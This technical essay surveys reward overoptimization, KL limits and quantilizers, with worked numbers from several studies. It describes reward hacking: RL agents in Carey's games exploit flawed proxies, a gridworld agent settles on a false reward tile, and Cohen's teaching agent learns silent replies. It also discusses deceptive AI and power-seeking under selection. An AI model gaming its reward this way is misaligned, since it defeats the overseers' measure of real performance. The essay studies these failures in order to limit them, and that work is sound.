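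The first result doesn't require independence. As the second section explained, a heavy-tailed score can reach any average with very little KL divergence. If true performance is light-tailed, such a small divergence cannot change its average much. But the theorem shows only that distributions with a high average score and little divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, in which case true performance might still improve.

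The third result applies to quantile selection. Suppose the score is true performance plus an independent error, where true performance is standard normal and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. Keeping only outputs that score above 3 takes 2.5 bits and raises average true performance to 0.84. Raising the threshold to 20 takes 8.6 bits, but average true performance is then only 0.10. A standard normal variable exceeds 20 with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹, while the error exceeds 20 once in 400 draws, so almost every output above that threshold scores highly because of a large error.

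In this example, too much selection erases the gain but leaves outputs no worse on average than the base distribution. The formulas of Gao and colleagues predict a worse outcome, in which the gold reward eventually falls below zero and keeps falling.

Heavy tails may not explain those measurements. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were approximately normally distributed. Scores for random strings were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one was so unlikely under the Llama model that using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence, and this would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible strings, so it cannot rule out heavy tails.

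Kwa and colleagues proved that selection should keep helping if the error is light-tailed and independent of true performance. Because Gao and colleagues observed a decline, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the two are not independent, and that answers with large errors also tend to be bad. Even an unbiased proxy can fail in this way. Suppose true performance is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of the average and is zero for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary outputs with large positive errors, and the true performance of these outputs is never above 1.

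### Direct alignment methods

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods use the formula for exponential tilting in reverse. If a model S is the result of tilting the base distribution B with strength λ, its probabilities reveal the score:

s(x) = (1/λ) · log[S(x)/B(x)] + a constant for each prompt

Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the constant. Developers can therefore train the model directly on people's choices, so that the preferred answer gains more probability relative to the base distribution than the rejected one.

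Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven settings for how far each model could move from the base distribution. They measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset.

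The curves again rose and fell. With the looser settings, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO. Penalizing long summaries changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well. The two formulas differ more beyond the peak. The whole gain is gone at 4 times the peak's KL divergence under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula. Designers can use either formula to estimate how much selection a task needs from the rising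 part of the curve, but neither is reliable for predicting the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to gaps in the data. Suppose two people disagree about which of two answers is better, and nobody has rated a third. DPO then fits the data equally well whenever the probabilities of the first two answers have changed by the same factor, even if nearly all the probability has moved to the third. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can move probability to answers that nobody has rated.

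### The same divergence at different model sizes

An amount of KL divergence that is safe for one model may be too much for another. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained the same three sizes of Pythia model on the same summarization task, this time with reinforcement learning. They replaced the KL penalty with an *entropy* bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its answers varied but doesn't depend on the base distribution.

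At low learning rates, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing immediately. The 2.8-billion-parameter model, also trained at a lowered learning rate, reached similar KL divergences but overoptimized severely and did not beat its starting point at any of the six bonus sizes. Runs with a KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate.

Once a model starts to drift, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, while the entropy bonus grows as answers become less likely and so can encourage further drift. In the stable runs, the 1-billion-parameter model performed about as well without the bonus.

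Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the tolerable KL divergence depends on the model, whereas the two models that Gao and colleagues tested peaked at almost the same divergence. However, Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, and they acknowledge that chance could explain why the middle-sized model did worst. It is safer for designers to recheck the limit on each new model, even within the same family and on the same task.

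### Recent curves without a KL penalty

Some recent training methods leave out the KL penalty and use the divergence only to monitor the model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) includes curves for nine such methods. The language model had 0.5 billion parameters, and the proxy agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows where five of the methods reached their highest gold reward, averaged over five runs. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

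| Method | Highest gold reward | Proxy score at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 39 bits |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 56 bits |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 48 bits |
| Training for the worst plausible reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 48 bits |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 1.43 | 2.53 | 47 bits |

The last three methods peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and proxy score, yet the best had almost twice the gold reward of the worst. Designers could not have identified the better model from either number alone. The gold reward here is on a different scale from that of Gao and colleagues, so the heights of the two sets of curves are not comparable.

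These divergences are far too large for the bound on harm to be useful. PPO's 39 bits of KL divergence imply a density cap of at least 39 bits, so the bound allows some outputs to become more than 500 billion times as likely. It would guarantee nothing even if the base harm rate were one in a billion. The trained model may still be harmless, but designers would have to test the model itself to show that.

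Researchers can still measure a curve without the penalty by estimating the divergence of each saved version of the model. But they need another way to decide when to stop, such as checking a gold reward that isn't used in training.

Rafailov and colleagues, Çağatan and Akgün, and Wang and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 6.9 billion parameters. It is unclear whether any developer still publishes reward-against-KL curves for its frontier models. Extrapolating from the older curves to frontier models would be risky, because Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

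## What has selecting from the top quantile achieved?

With quantile selection, designers set the density cap by choosing q, so they can compare the performance-versus-divergence curve directly with the selection budget. After reinforcement learning, they often don't know the model's density cap.

Recordings of people doing the task can serve as the base distribution. Designers then make the curve in four steps:

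1. Rank the recorded demonstrations by proxy score.
2. Keep the top fraction q and train a model to imitate them.
3. Let the model do the task and measure its true performance.
4. Repeat for several values of q and plot true performance against log₂(1/q).

Plain imitation of all the demonstrations (q = 1) is the starting point of the curve, at 0 bits.

### Three games with flawed scores

Carey altered three standard test environments so that the proxy score differed from true performance.

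| Task | Demonstrations | True performance | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Reaching the goal in few steps | How far right the car is at each step |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 3,835 | Staying up and travelling far | Average forward lean |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Game score |

For the demonstrations, Carey played Mountain Car, recorded Hopper games with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took pinball games from a public dataset. The imitators learned by *behavioural cloning*, in which a neural network learns to predict the action a person took in each situation. Carey compared quantile selection with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy score.

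The reinforcement learning agents all exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between the bumpers. Quantile selection had better true performance than these agents in all three tasks.

Quantilization did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, keeping the top hundredth did substantially better than imitating everything, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilization did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the reinforcement learning agents but not of imitation.

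The paper is also inconsistent about which values of q it covers. The methods description gives a range from 0.5 to 0.125, or 1 to 3 bits, but the main results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The one clear gain over imitation, at q = 0.01, is therefore outside that range.

If the figure is right, a Hopper target that was reached only at q = 0.01 needs between 3.3 bits (q = 0.1) and 6.6 bits (q = 0.01). Carey tried no values in between, so the range can't be narrowed. The earlier budget of 3.3 bits allows only q = 0.1, which did not improve substantially on imitation.

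### Choosing q from the guarantee

Designers can also choose q before running any experiment, by maximizing Taylor's guarantee from the second section: the average proxy score of the top fraction q, minus k/q. It requires that the *hidden reward* h(x), which is true performance minus the proxy score, is never positive and averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The proof takes one line. Quantile selection gives each output x a probability S(x) of at most B(x)/q, so B(x) is at least q·S(x), and since h(x) is never positive,

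−k ≤ Σ B(x)·h(x) ≤ q · Σ S(x)·h(x)

Dividing by q shows that the average hidden reward after selection is at least −k/q.

The second inequality fails if hidden reward can be positive. Suppose that the best of the eight letters from the first section has a hidden loss of 80 grades and the worst has a hidden benefit of 80. The two cancel in the base distribution, so k is 0, but someone who keeps only the best letter loses 80 grades. If hidden benefits have an upper limit, designers can still use the weaker guarantee from the second section.

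The table gives the guaranteed average grade for the eight letters, graded 1 to 8 by the proxy score, at three levels of hidden loss.

| Letters kept | Density cap | k = 0.5 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 0 bits | 4.00 | 2.50 | **0.50** |
| Top 6 | 0.42 bits | 4.83 | **2.83** | 0.17 |
| Top 4 | 1 bit | 5.50 | 2.50 | −1.50 |
| Top 3 | 1.42 bits | **5.67** | 1.67 | −3.67 |
| Top 2 | 2 bits | 5.50 | −0.50 | −8.50 |
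| Top 1 | 3 bits | 4.00 | −8.00 | −24.00 |

As the hidden loss grows, the best choice moves from the top three letters to the top six and then to plain imitation. The guarantee is (total grade of the kept letters − 8k) / (number of kept letters), so adding a letter raises it exactly when the letter's grade is higher than the current guarantee. With k = 0.5, the guarantee for the top two letters is 5.5. Adding the grade-6 letter raises it to 5.67, and then adding the grade-5 letter would lower it.

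By the same rule, plain imitation has the best guarantee when even the worst letter is worth keeping, which happens here once k exceeds 3.5. In general, this happens when k is at least the gap between the average and the lowest proxy score. According to *When to use quantilization*, selection is most useful when some fairly common actions score well above the average. Extreme selection almost never has the best guarantee if k is above zero, because the average score would have to grow faster than 1/q to make up for the loss.

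Designers still have to estimate k, and rare losses make this hard. If one demonstration in 10,000 has a hidden loss of 1,000, these losses add 0.1 to k, but designers who checked 500 random demonstrations would miss them about 95% of the time. If they then assumed k was zero, they would select far too strongly.

### Why theory and results disagreed

Of Carey's three tasks, only Video Pinball met the condition for the guarantee, because its bumper penalty can only lower true performance. In the other two, Carey placed no limit on hidden reward in either direction, so only plain imitation had a guarantee. The clear improvement nevertheless came in one of these two, Hopper.

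The results are consistent with the theorem, which sets a minimum for true performance that can be lower than what plain imitation achieves. The theorem also applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's models were trained on only a sample from the base distribution and imitated the selected part imperfectly.

The imitation seems to have been especially poor in Video Pinball, where the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell. An exact quantilizer's average proxy score never falls as q shrinks, and it should rise whenever the demonstrations differ in score, so the pinball result is weak evidence about quantile selection itself. The proxy score did rise in Mountain Car and Hopper.

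Hopper also had the most data, with about 38 demonstrations in the top 1%, compared with 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Forward lean correlated with good performance among the human players, so the models were imitating better games. The reinforcement learning agent fell over because it was free to lean in ways that no player had.

An imperfect imitator can also have no density cap. The Hopper players could apply only full force, no force or full reverse force at each joint. The trained model applied the average of its predictions, which might be a force that no player could choose. Such a force has a base probability of zero, so the worst-case loss again has no limit. The 6.6-bit cap therefore applies to the selected demonstrations, but the trained model's cap may be infinite.

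An experiment with real robots shows that selection can fail to help even without a flawed proxy. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) ranked demonstrations by how well they completed the task and trained imitators on the best ones. The table gives the results for the hardest task, picking up and placing an object.

| Demonstrations kept | Density cap | Number kept | Average score |
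|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 bits | about 608 | 0.818 |
| Top 90% | 0.15 bits | 548 | 0.789 |
| Top 70% | 0.51 bits | 426 | 0.789 |
| Top 50% | 1 bit | 304 | 0.723 |

The scores varied by about 0.2 to 0.3, so the decline could be due to chance. But keeping the top 90% also gave slightly lower averages in the three easier tasks. Most of the demonstrations were already good, so selection could improve little and still discarded data.

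*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) points out that low-scoring demonstrations can contain useful information about how to act. Its theoretical results for imitating the top fraction also require every situation to have some chance of leading to a high score. If a tenth of the demonstrations start from a difficult position and none of them rank near the top, the imitator never learns what to do from that position.

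### A gridworld without demonstrations

An earlier experiment avoided imitation errors by letting the agent explore for itself. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) used a grid of 25 tiles with one false tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. The quantilizing agent visits every tile, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

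A standard reinforcement learning agent settled on the false tile and averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. The quantilizing agent's average over 100 runs was higher in every case.

| Goal tiles | Density cap | Expected true reward | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 bits | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3.1 bits | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.3 bits | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

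The cap and the expected reward follow from the definition of the agent. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, since only the goals and the false tile have observed rewards above 0.1, so each grid gives one point rather than a curve in bits. With one goal tile, the results at the two higher thresholds are too low to be due to chance, so the agent probably didn't follow the definition exactly.

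Everitt and colleagues also show how to choose the threshold from the share c of states with false rewards. They assume that high rewards are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a reward of δ or more, for every δ. In the worst case, all the false states pass the threshold and have a true reward of zero, which leaves an average of at least

δ · [1 − c/(1 − δ)]

The guaranteed average true reward is highest at δ = 1 − √c, where it equals (1 − √c)². If one state in 1,000 has a false reward (c = 0.001), the agent keeps at least the top 3.2% of states, which takes at most 5 bits of selection, and averages a true reward of at least 0.94. The gridworld doesn't meet the assumption behind this guarantee, because most of its tiles have a reward of only 0.1.

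Choosing at random among high-scoring strategies gives less protection when many of them exploit the same flaw. Everitt and colleagues therefore designed a general version of the agent that chooses among strategies whose rewards come from different states. They consider it impractical to run because it must estimate the value of every possible strategy.

### Generative models trained on their best outputs

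A model's own outputs can take the place of human demonstrations. Developers generate many outputs, keep the highest-scoring ones and train the model further on them. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, work out what distribution this aims at. If developers keep the top K of every M outputs, the chance of keeping an output at quantile u of the base distribution is

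Σ C(M − 1, j) · u^(M−1−j) · (1 − u)^j, summed over j from 0 to K − 1

Suppose selection keeps the best K of M outputs. Dividing the probability that an output of a given quality is kept by K/M gives the factor by which selection makes that output more likely. The factor is largest for the best possible output, where it equals M/K, so the density cap is log₂(M/K) bits. The KL divergence also depends on the batch size. Keeping the better of two outputs takes 0.28 bits, keeping the best two of four takes 0.43, and keeping the top half of a very large batch takes almost 1. The cap is 1 bit in all three cases, provided that the model learns the selected distribution exactly.

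A full quantile curve would show a language model's true performance at a series of proxy-score cut-offs, but none seems to be available. Recent experiments cover parts of such a curve or study related kinds of filtering.

Training on only the top-scoring samples helped in one image-generation experiment and mostly failed in another. In *CRAFT* (2026), training on the 100 highest-scoring of 2,312 samples, a selection of 4.5 bits, worked better than training on all of them or on 500 random ones. The 2,312 samples had already passed a filter, so the total selection was more than 4.5 bits. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) reports a much milder selection of 0.8 bits, which kept 204,181 of 357,300 samples. This selection did not improve the model on three of four benchmarks or on part of the fourth. Weighting the samples by their scores instead worked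 better on every benchmark.

For language models, the results depend on how much data remains after filtering. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on its own answers, varying the number of answers per problem (1, 4 or 8) and the strictness of filtering. On programming problems, training on unfiltered answers made the model worse, while training on filtered answers improved it. Stricter filtering helped only when there were enough answers before filtering.

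*Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) found a similar limit when filtering out problems on which the model's answers were too inconsistent. Performance improved as the threshold tightened from 1.0 to 0.3, then declined between 0.3 and 0.1 as too few problems remained. This experiment selected problems rather than answers, so its thresholds don't convert into bits of selection on the model's answers.

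The curve may also have more than one turning point. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes training Llama-2-7B-Chat on growing subsets of quality-filtered data. Performance rose at first, fell as weaker examples were added, and rose again once the subset was large. Developers who tried only two or three cut-offs could easily miss this pattern.

Researchers can avoid the shortage of data by generating more outputs, which is much cheaper than recording more human demonstrations. The top 1% of 100,000 outputs still contains 1,000 examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends comparing each selected set with a random one. If the two sets are the same size, any difference in performance comes from the selection rather than from having less data.

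Filtering can also change behaviour that the score doesn't measure. *CacheRL* (2026) trained an agent to use software tools, keeping the 673 of 1,527 examples with the best answers, a selection of 1.2 bits. Training on these alone reduced the agent's tool-calling rate from 83% to 52%. The selected examples averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data, partly because an earlier filter had removed examples with more than five calls. Adding the original data back restored the agent's range of tool use and kept the improvement in its answers.

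## When does a task need more selection than is safe?

A task needs too much selection when its required bits exceed the selection budget. A task can also fail because its target is higher than the peak of the true-performance curve, or because the target depends on outputs that the base distribution never produces. Designers benefit from knowing which problem they have, because tolerating more harm helps only when the budget is too small.

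### A target beyond the budget

In the earlier example with standard normal scores, reaching an average of +2 means keeping the top 5.8%, which takes 4.1 bits, 0.8 more than the budget of 3.3. With that much selection, the harm rate could rise from one in a million to 17.2 in a million, 1.7 times what the designers tolerate.

The task would fit if the designers accepted the budget's maximum average of +1.75, tolerated 17.2 harmful outputs in a million, or showed that the base harm rate is at most 0.58 in a million. Aiming for an average of +3 could raise the harm rate to about 28 times the tolerated level, and aiming for +4 could raise it to about 1,200 times.

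### A target beyond the peak

When selection by a flawed proxy eventually lowers true performance, the peak may come well before the budget runs out. Suppose that an output's true performance equals its quantile u, except in the top tenth, where outputs exploit a flaw in the proxy and are worth nothing. The average true performance of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.9^(n+1)

Performance is 0.41 with one draw, 0.49 with three and 0.29 with ten. The budget allows ten draws, but no number of draws reaches a target of 0.6, and using all ten would leave performance lower than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a real example, in which the accuracy of standard best-of-n on *GSM8k*, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows.

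Khalaf and colleagues show how to find the peak from a single set of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. They convert the proxy scores to quantiles, write r(u) for the true performance at quantile u, and solve for the n at which the slope of the curve is zero:

average over u of r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) = 0

In the example the solution is n = 2.6, so designers need to compare only two and three draws. The curve can also fall from the start, in which case the best choice is no selection, or fall before it rises. Designers with a small budget can misread a curve that falls before it rises, because the target may be attainable at 8 bits even though every amount of selection up to 3.3 bits makes the outputs worse.

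### Outputs that the base distribution never produces

If every letter is graded between 1 and 8, selecting among them cannot raise the average grade to 9. For a pass-or-fail task, the required selection, log₂(s/p), is infinite when the base success rate p is zero. Designers who see only a long run of failures cannot tell whether success is impossible or just rare.

Designers can often tell that a task needs more selection than is safe without knowing exactly how much it needs. A budget of 3.3 bits can raise a success rate at most tenfold, so a model can't reach a required rate of 90% unless its base rate is at least 9%. With a base rate that high, it would fail 32 times in a row less than 5% of the time. After 32 straight failures, designers can conclude with 95% confidence that the task exceeds the budget. They would need many more attempts to learn whether a larger budget could be enough.

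### Why a KL limit gives little protection

A KL limit of 2 nats is just enough for tilting to reach +2, but it also allows the worst-case harm rate of 18% mentioned in the second section. To see where that figure comes from, sort all outputs into two groups, harmful and harmless. Merging outputs into groups can never increase the KL divergence. If p is the base harm rate and h is the harm rate after selection, then

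h·log(h/p) + (1 − h)·log[(1 − h)/(1 − p)] ≤ 2

The left-hand side is the binary divergence from the section on pass-or-fail tasks. It is zero at h = p and rises steadily to log(1/p) at h = 1, so it equals 2 at exactly one harm rate above p. With p at one in a million, that harm rate is about 0.18, where the divergence's two terms are 2.16 and −0.16, which add up to 2. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same root to find a worst-case probability under a KL limit.

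The harm rate would reach 18% only if the method made every harmful output about 179,000 times as likely and every other output 18% less likely. Starting from a much safer base distribution hardly helps, because the formula depends on the logarithm of that distribution's harm rate.

| Base harm rate | Highest harm rate with a KL limit of 2 nats | Highest harm rate with a density cap of 4.1 bits |
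|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 18% | 17 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 11% | 17 in 1,000,000,000 |

The 18% is a worst case over every method that stays within the limit. Tilting to +2 does less damage, producing harmful outputs 0.3% of the time even if they are the highest-scoring millionth of the base distribution. But designers who know only a trained model's KL divergence cannot assume that training shifted probability the way tilting does. Kwa and colleagues approximate the KL divergence needed to raise a rare output from probability q to a larger but still small probability α as α·log(α/q) nats. Making a one-in-a-million output appear 1% of the time therefore takes about 0.09 nats, less than a twentieth of the 2-nat limit.

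To guarantee a harm rate of at most one in 100,000, a KL limit would have to be about 0.000014 nats. If scores are normally distributed, a limit that small would allow the average score to rise by at most 0.005 standard deviations. Designers who need a guarantee against rare harms should therefore state both the requirement and the budget as density caps.

### Bits per step and bits per task

Designers also need to decide whether the budget covers one token (a short piece of text), one answer or a whole task. Suppose an agent keeps the top 71% of its options at each of 20 steps. Each step takes half a bit, but the caps can add up to 10 bits, making some sequences 1,024 times as likely. If one base sequence in a million is harmful, the bound on harm rises to about one in a thousand, or 100 times the tolerated rate. A budget of 3.3 bits for the whole sequence allows 0.17 bits per step, so the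 agent can discard at most the bottom 11% of its options each time.

KL divergence accumulates too. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives the rule for two stages, where the total is the divergence of the first choice plus the average divergence of what follows, given that choice. The average is weighted by how often the agent makes each first choice after selection, so the total includes the divergence in any unusual situations the agent moves into.

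The sum of the caps can be too pessimistic. If a single step causes the harm, and the base harm rate per step is at most p whatever happened before, half a bit of selection per step raises that rate by a factor of at most 1.41. Over 20 steps, the probability of harm is at most 20 × 1.41 × p. Designers can use this lower figure only if they know the base distribution is safe in every situation the agent might reach.

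They cannot use it for harm that builds up over many steps. MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer gives the example of an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market and accidentally causes a crash. A series of individually ordinary trades might still be unusual as a whole, so the budget has to cover the whole series.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested how much an agent can change under a limit on total KL divergence. The agent played a teacher and received a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the base distribution. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens.

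With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. Empty replies from the student counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5 out of 1. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but could not fully reach it. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

Most of the divergence came near the start, while the agent was establishing the pattern. After several empty replies, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to another, so continuing added little divergence. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the total limit the same, the average divergence per token fell. However, empty replies remained about as frequent under the 10-nat limit and became more frequent under the 20-nat limit. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average per token is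 low, and Cohen and colleagues recommend using the total. The experiment had only three usable agents at each limit.

### Whose harm rate goes into the budget?

The harm bound is relative to the distribution the designers sample from, which may be less safe than the one they trust. Carey points out that prompting a language model is a form of selection from human text, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, the prompt alone uses about 30 bits. Designers who trust human text as a whole would then have no selection budget left. They can instead treat the prompted model as the base distribution, but then they have to measure its harm rate.

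A model that imitates trusted people has a similar problem. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the model takes it once in a million times because its training data didn't rule it out. An agent can then stay close to the model and still take that action. Cohen and colleagues show that both the agent and the trusted people can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the model while the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

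They also give a theoretical reason to expect such actions in new situations. Their ideal predictor weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the variant has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, and no earlier observation can distinguish the two. After the event, about Δ bits of selection are enough to make the agent maximize reward, even if no human would act that way.

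More human data does little to raise this threshold, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The harm bound still holds, since the reward-maximizing behaviour counts towards the model's own base harm rate. But the result shows why designers cannot infer that rate from how often the people did harm. The result is also hard to apply numerically, because nobody can run the ideal predictor or knows Δ for a real model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher experiment didn't test whether near-optimal behaviour is generally simple.

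### How harmful outputs score

Selection raises harm to the limit set by the density cap only if every harmful output scores high enough. Suppose the harmful outputs' scores are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but have a different average. The table shows how the harm rate changes when designers select for an overall average of +2.

| Average score of harmful outputs | Share of them in the top 5.8% | Change in harm rate, quantile selection | Change in harm rate, tilting |
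|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% | × 0.09 | × 0.14 |
| 0 | 5.8% | × 1 | × 1 |
| +1 | 28% | × 4.9 | × 7.4 |
| +2 | 67% | × 11 | × 55 |
| +3 | 92% | × 16 | × 403 |

Designers who tolerate a tenfold increase in the rate of harmful outputs could use quantile selection in the first three cases, even though the task needs more selection than the general bound allows. Keeping the top 5.8% of outputs stays within the tenfold limit if no more than 58% of harmful outputs score that highly.

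Showing this requires a sample of harmful outputs. If 5 of 20 score in the top 5.8%, we can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 46%, and the target is acceptable. But if only one output in a million is harmful, finding 20 takes about 20 million draws. Testers could produce harmful examples deliberately, but those might score differently from harmful outputs that occur naturally.

The relation between score and harm can also change in response to selection. One example, from a discussion under *When to use quantilization*, is a school that hires randomly from teachers whose students score above a threshold. If the teachers know the rule, all of them may teach to the test as much as they can. Past records would then be little help in estimating how much of a high score is real.

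Quantile selection can fail even when designers know everything about the scores, because its cut-off may be too loose, too strict or useless at any level. For example, a designer might face either of two sets of 1,000 equally likely plans. In the first set, 900 ordinary plans have a proxy score and true performance of 1, 90 good plans have 5 for both, and 10 plans exploit the proxy, with a proxy score of 10 but a true performance of −20. The second set has 90 more ordinary plans instead of the good ones.

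| Plans kept | Density cap | Average true performance, with good plans | Average true performance, without good plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 bits | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Top 50% | 1 bit | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| Top 10% | 3.3 bits | 2.50 | −1.10 |
| Top 2% | 5.6 bits | −7.50 | −9.50 |
| Top 1% | 6.6 bits | −20 | −20 |

When some of the available plans are good, keeping the top-scoring half lets in too many ordinary ones, and keeping only the top 2% leaves too high a share of exploits. Keeping the top tenth works well. If none of the plans are good, the only way to score highly is to exploit the proxy, so any amount of selection makes the result worse and designers need a different score.

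### Is useful selection always dangerous?

Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that selection makes a model more dangerous as well as more capable. A model that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare in the base distribution. Strong selection makes rare outcomes more likely. The model might write as a biologist on the best day of her life, as a more capable biologist than any who exists, or as a deceptive AI that pretends to be human.

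One reply is that quantilizers were never meant to be safer than the generative model they sample from. They are an alternative to systems that maximize a score directly, for tasks where the base distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. Two other points from the same discussion are that an unsafe base distribution is a bigger problem than the statistical drawbacks of filtering, and that the guarantee fails if hidden costs have no limit. Jermyn's doubts are strongest for tasks that need much more selection than the defence of quantilizers assumes.

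The two formulas for required bits and budget show where the line falls. Let u be the base probability of a useful output, s the required success rate, p the base harm rate and t the tolerated harm rate. The task fits if log₂(s/u) is at most log₂(t/p), which means

u/p ≥ s/t

If we need a 90% success rate and can tolerate harm in one output in 100,000, useful outputs must be at least 90,000 times as common as harmful ones. A letter-writing model that succeeds in 9% of drafts and causes harm in one in a million just meets this condition. Another model might solve a chemistry problem once in a billion attempts and produce a catastrophic plan once in a trillion. Its useful outputs are only 1,000 times as common as its harmful ones, so selecting for a 90% success rate could raise the probability of catastrophe to nearly one in a thousand.

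Jermyn's conclusion therefore holds for the guarantee whenever useful outputs are nearly as rare as harmful ones, but the actual danger still depends on how the harmful outputs score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends a result about power-seeking to quantilizers. It shows that, for most ways of assigning values to outcomes, a quantilizer is at least as likely to choose from a suitably larger set of outcomes as from a smaller one. This is a formal reason for concern about some kinds of score, because options that give an agent power tend to keep more outcomes open.

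But the proof assumes a base distribution in which all options are equally likely, so the larger set has an advantage even before selection. The paper conjectures that the result also holds when every option in the larger set is at least as likely as every option in the smaller set. Neither version covers a base distribution in which people rarely seize power, which is where designers hope to start.

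Another reply to Jermyn proposes *online generative modelling*, in which developers feed a model's outputs back into its training so that its standard for good work gradually rises. They could keep asking for the work of a fairly good biologist and get better work over time. Jermyn considers this better than asking directly for superhuman work but still worries that a gradual path could lead from an average human to a dangerous model. The bit count supports this caution. If each round keeps the top half of the previous round's outputs and the model learns exactly that distribution, each round takes 1 bit of selection, and ten rounds take 10 bits relative to the original model.

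### Comparing two uncertain numbers

Designers have to estimate both the requirement and the budget, so they should compare intervals. Suppose they find 5 harmful outputs in 5 million draws. Their best estimate of the base harm rate is one in a million, but the 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 2.33 in a million. With a tolerance of one in 100,000, the interval for the budget is 2.1 to 4.9 bits. If the measured curve puts the requirement between 3.5 and 4.7 bits, the intervals overlap.

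The task would clearly fit the budget if the whole requirement interval were below the budget interval, and would clearly exceed it if the whole requirement interval were above. When the intervals overlap, it is safer to treat the task as over budget until better data arrive, because wrongly treating it as within budget causes harm, while the opposite mistake loses performance. In the meantime, designers can cap selection at the lower end of the budget interval. A cap of 2.1 bits keeps the top 23% and gives an average of +1.3.

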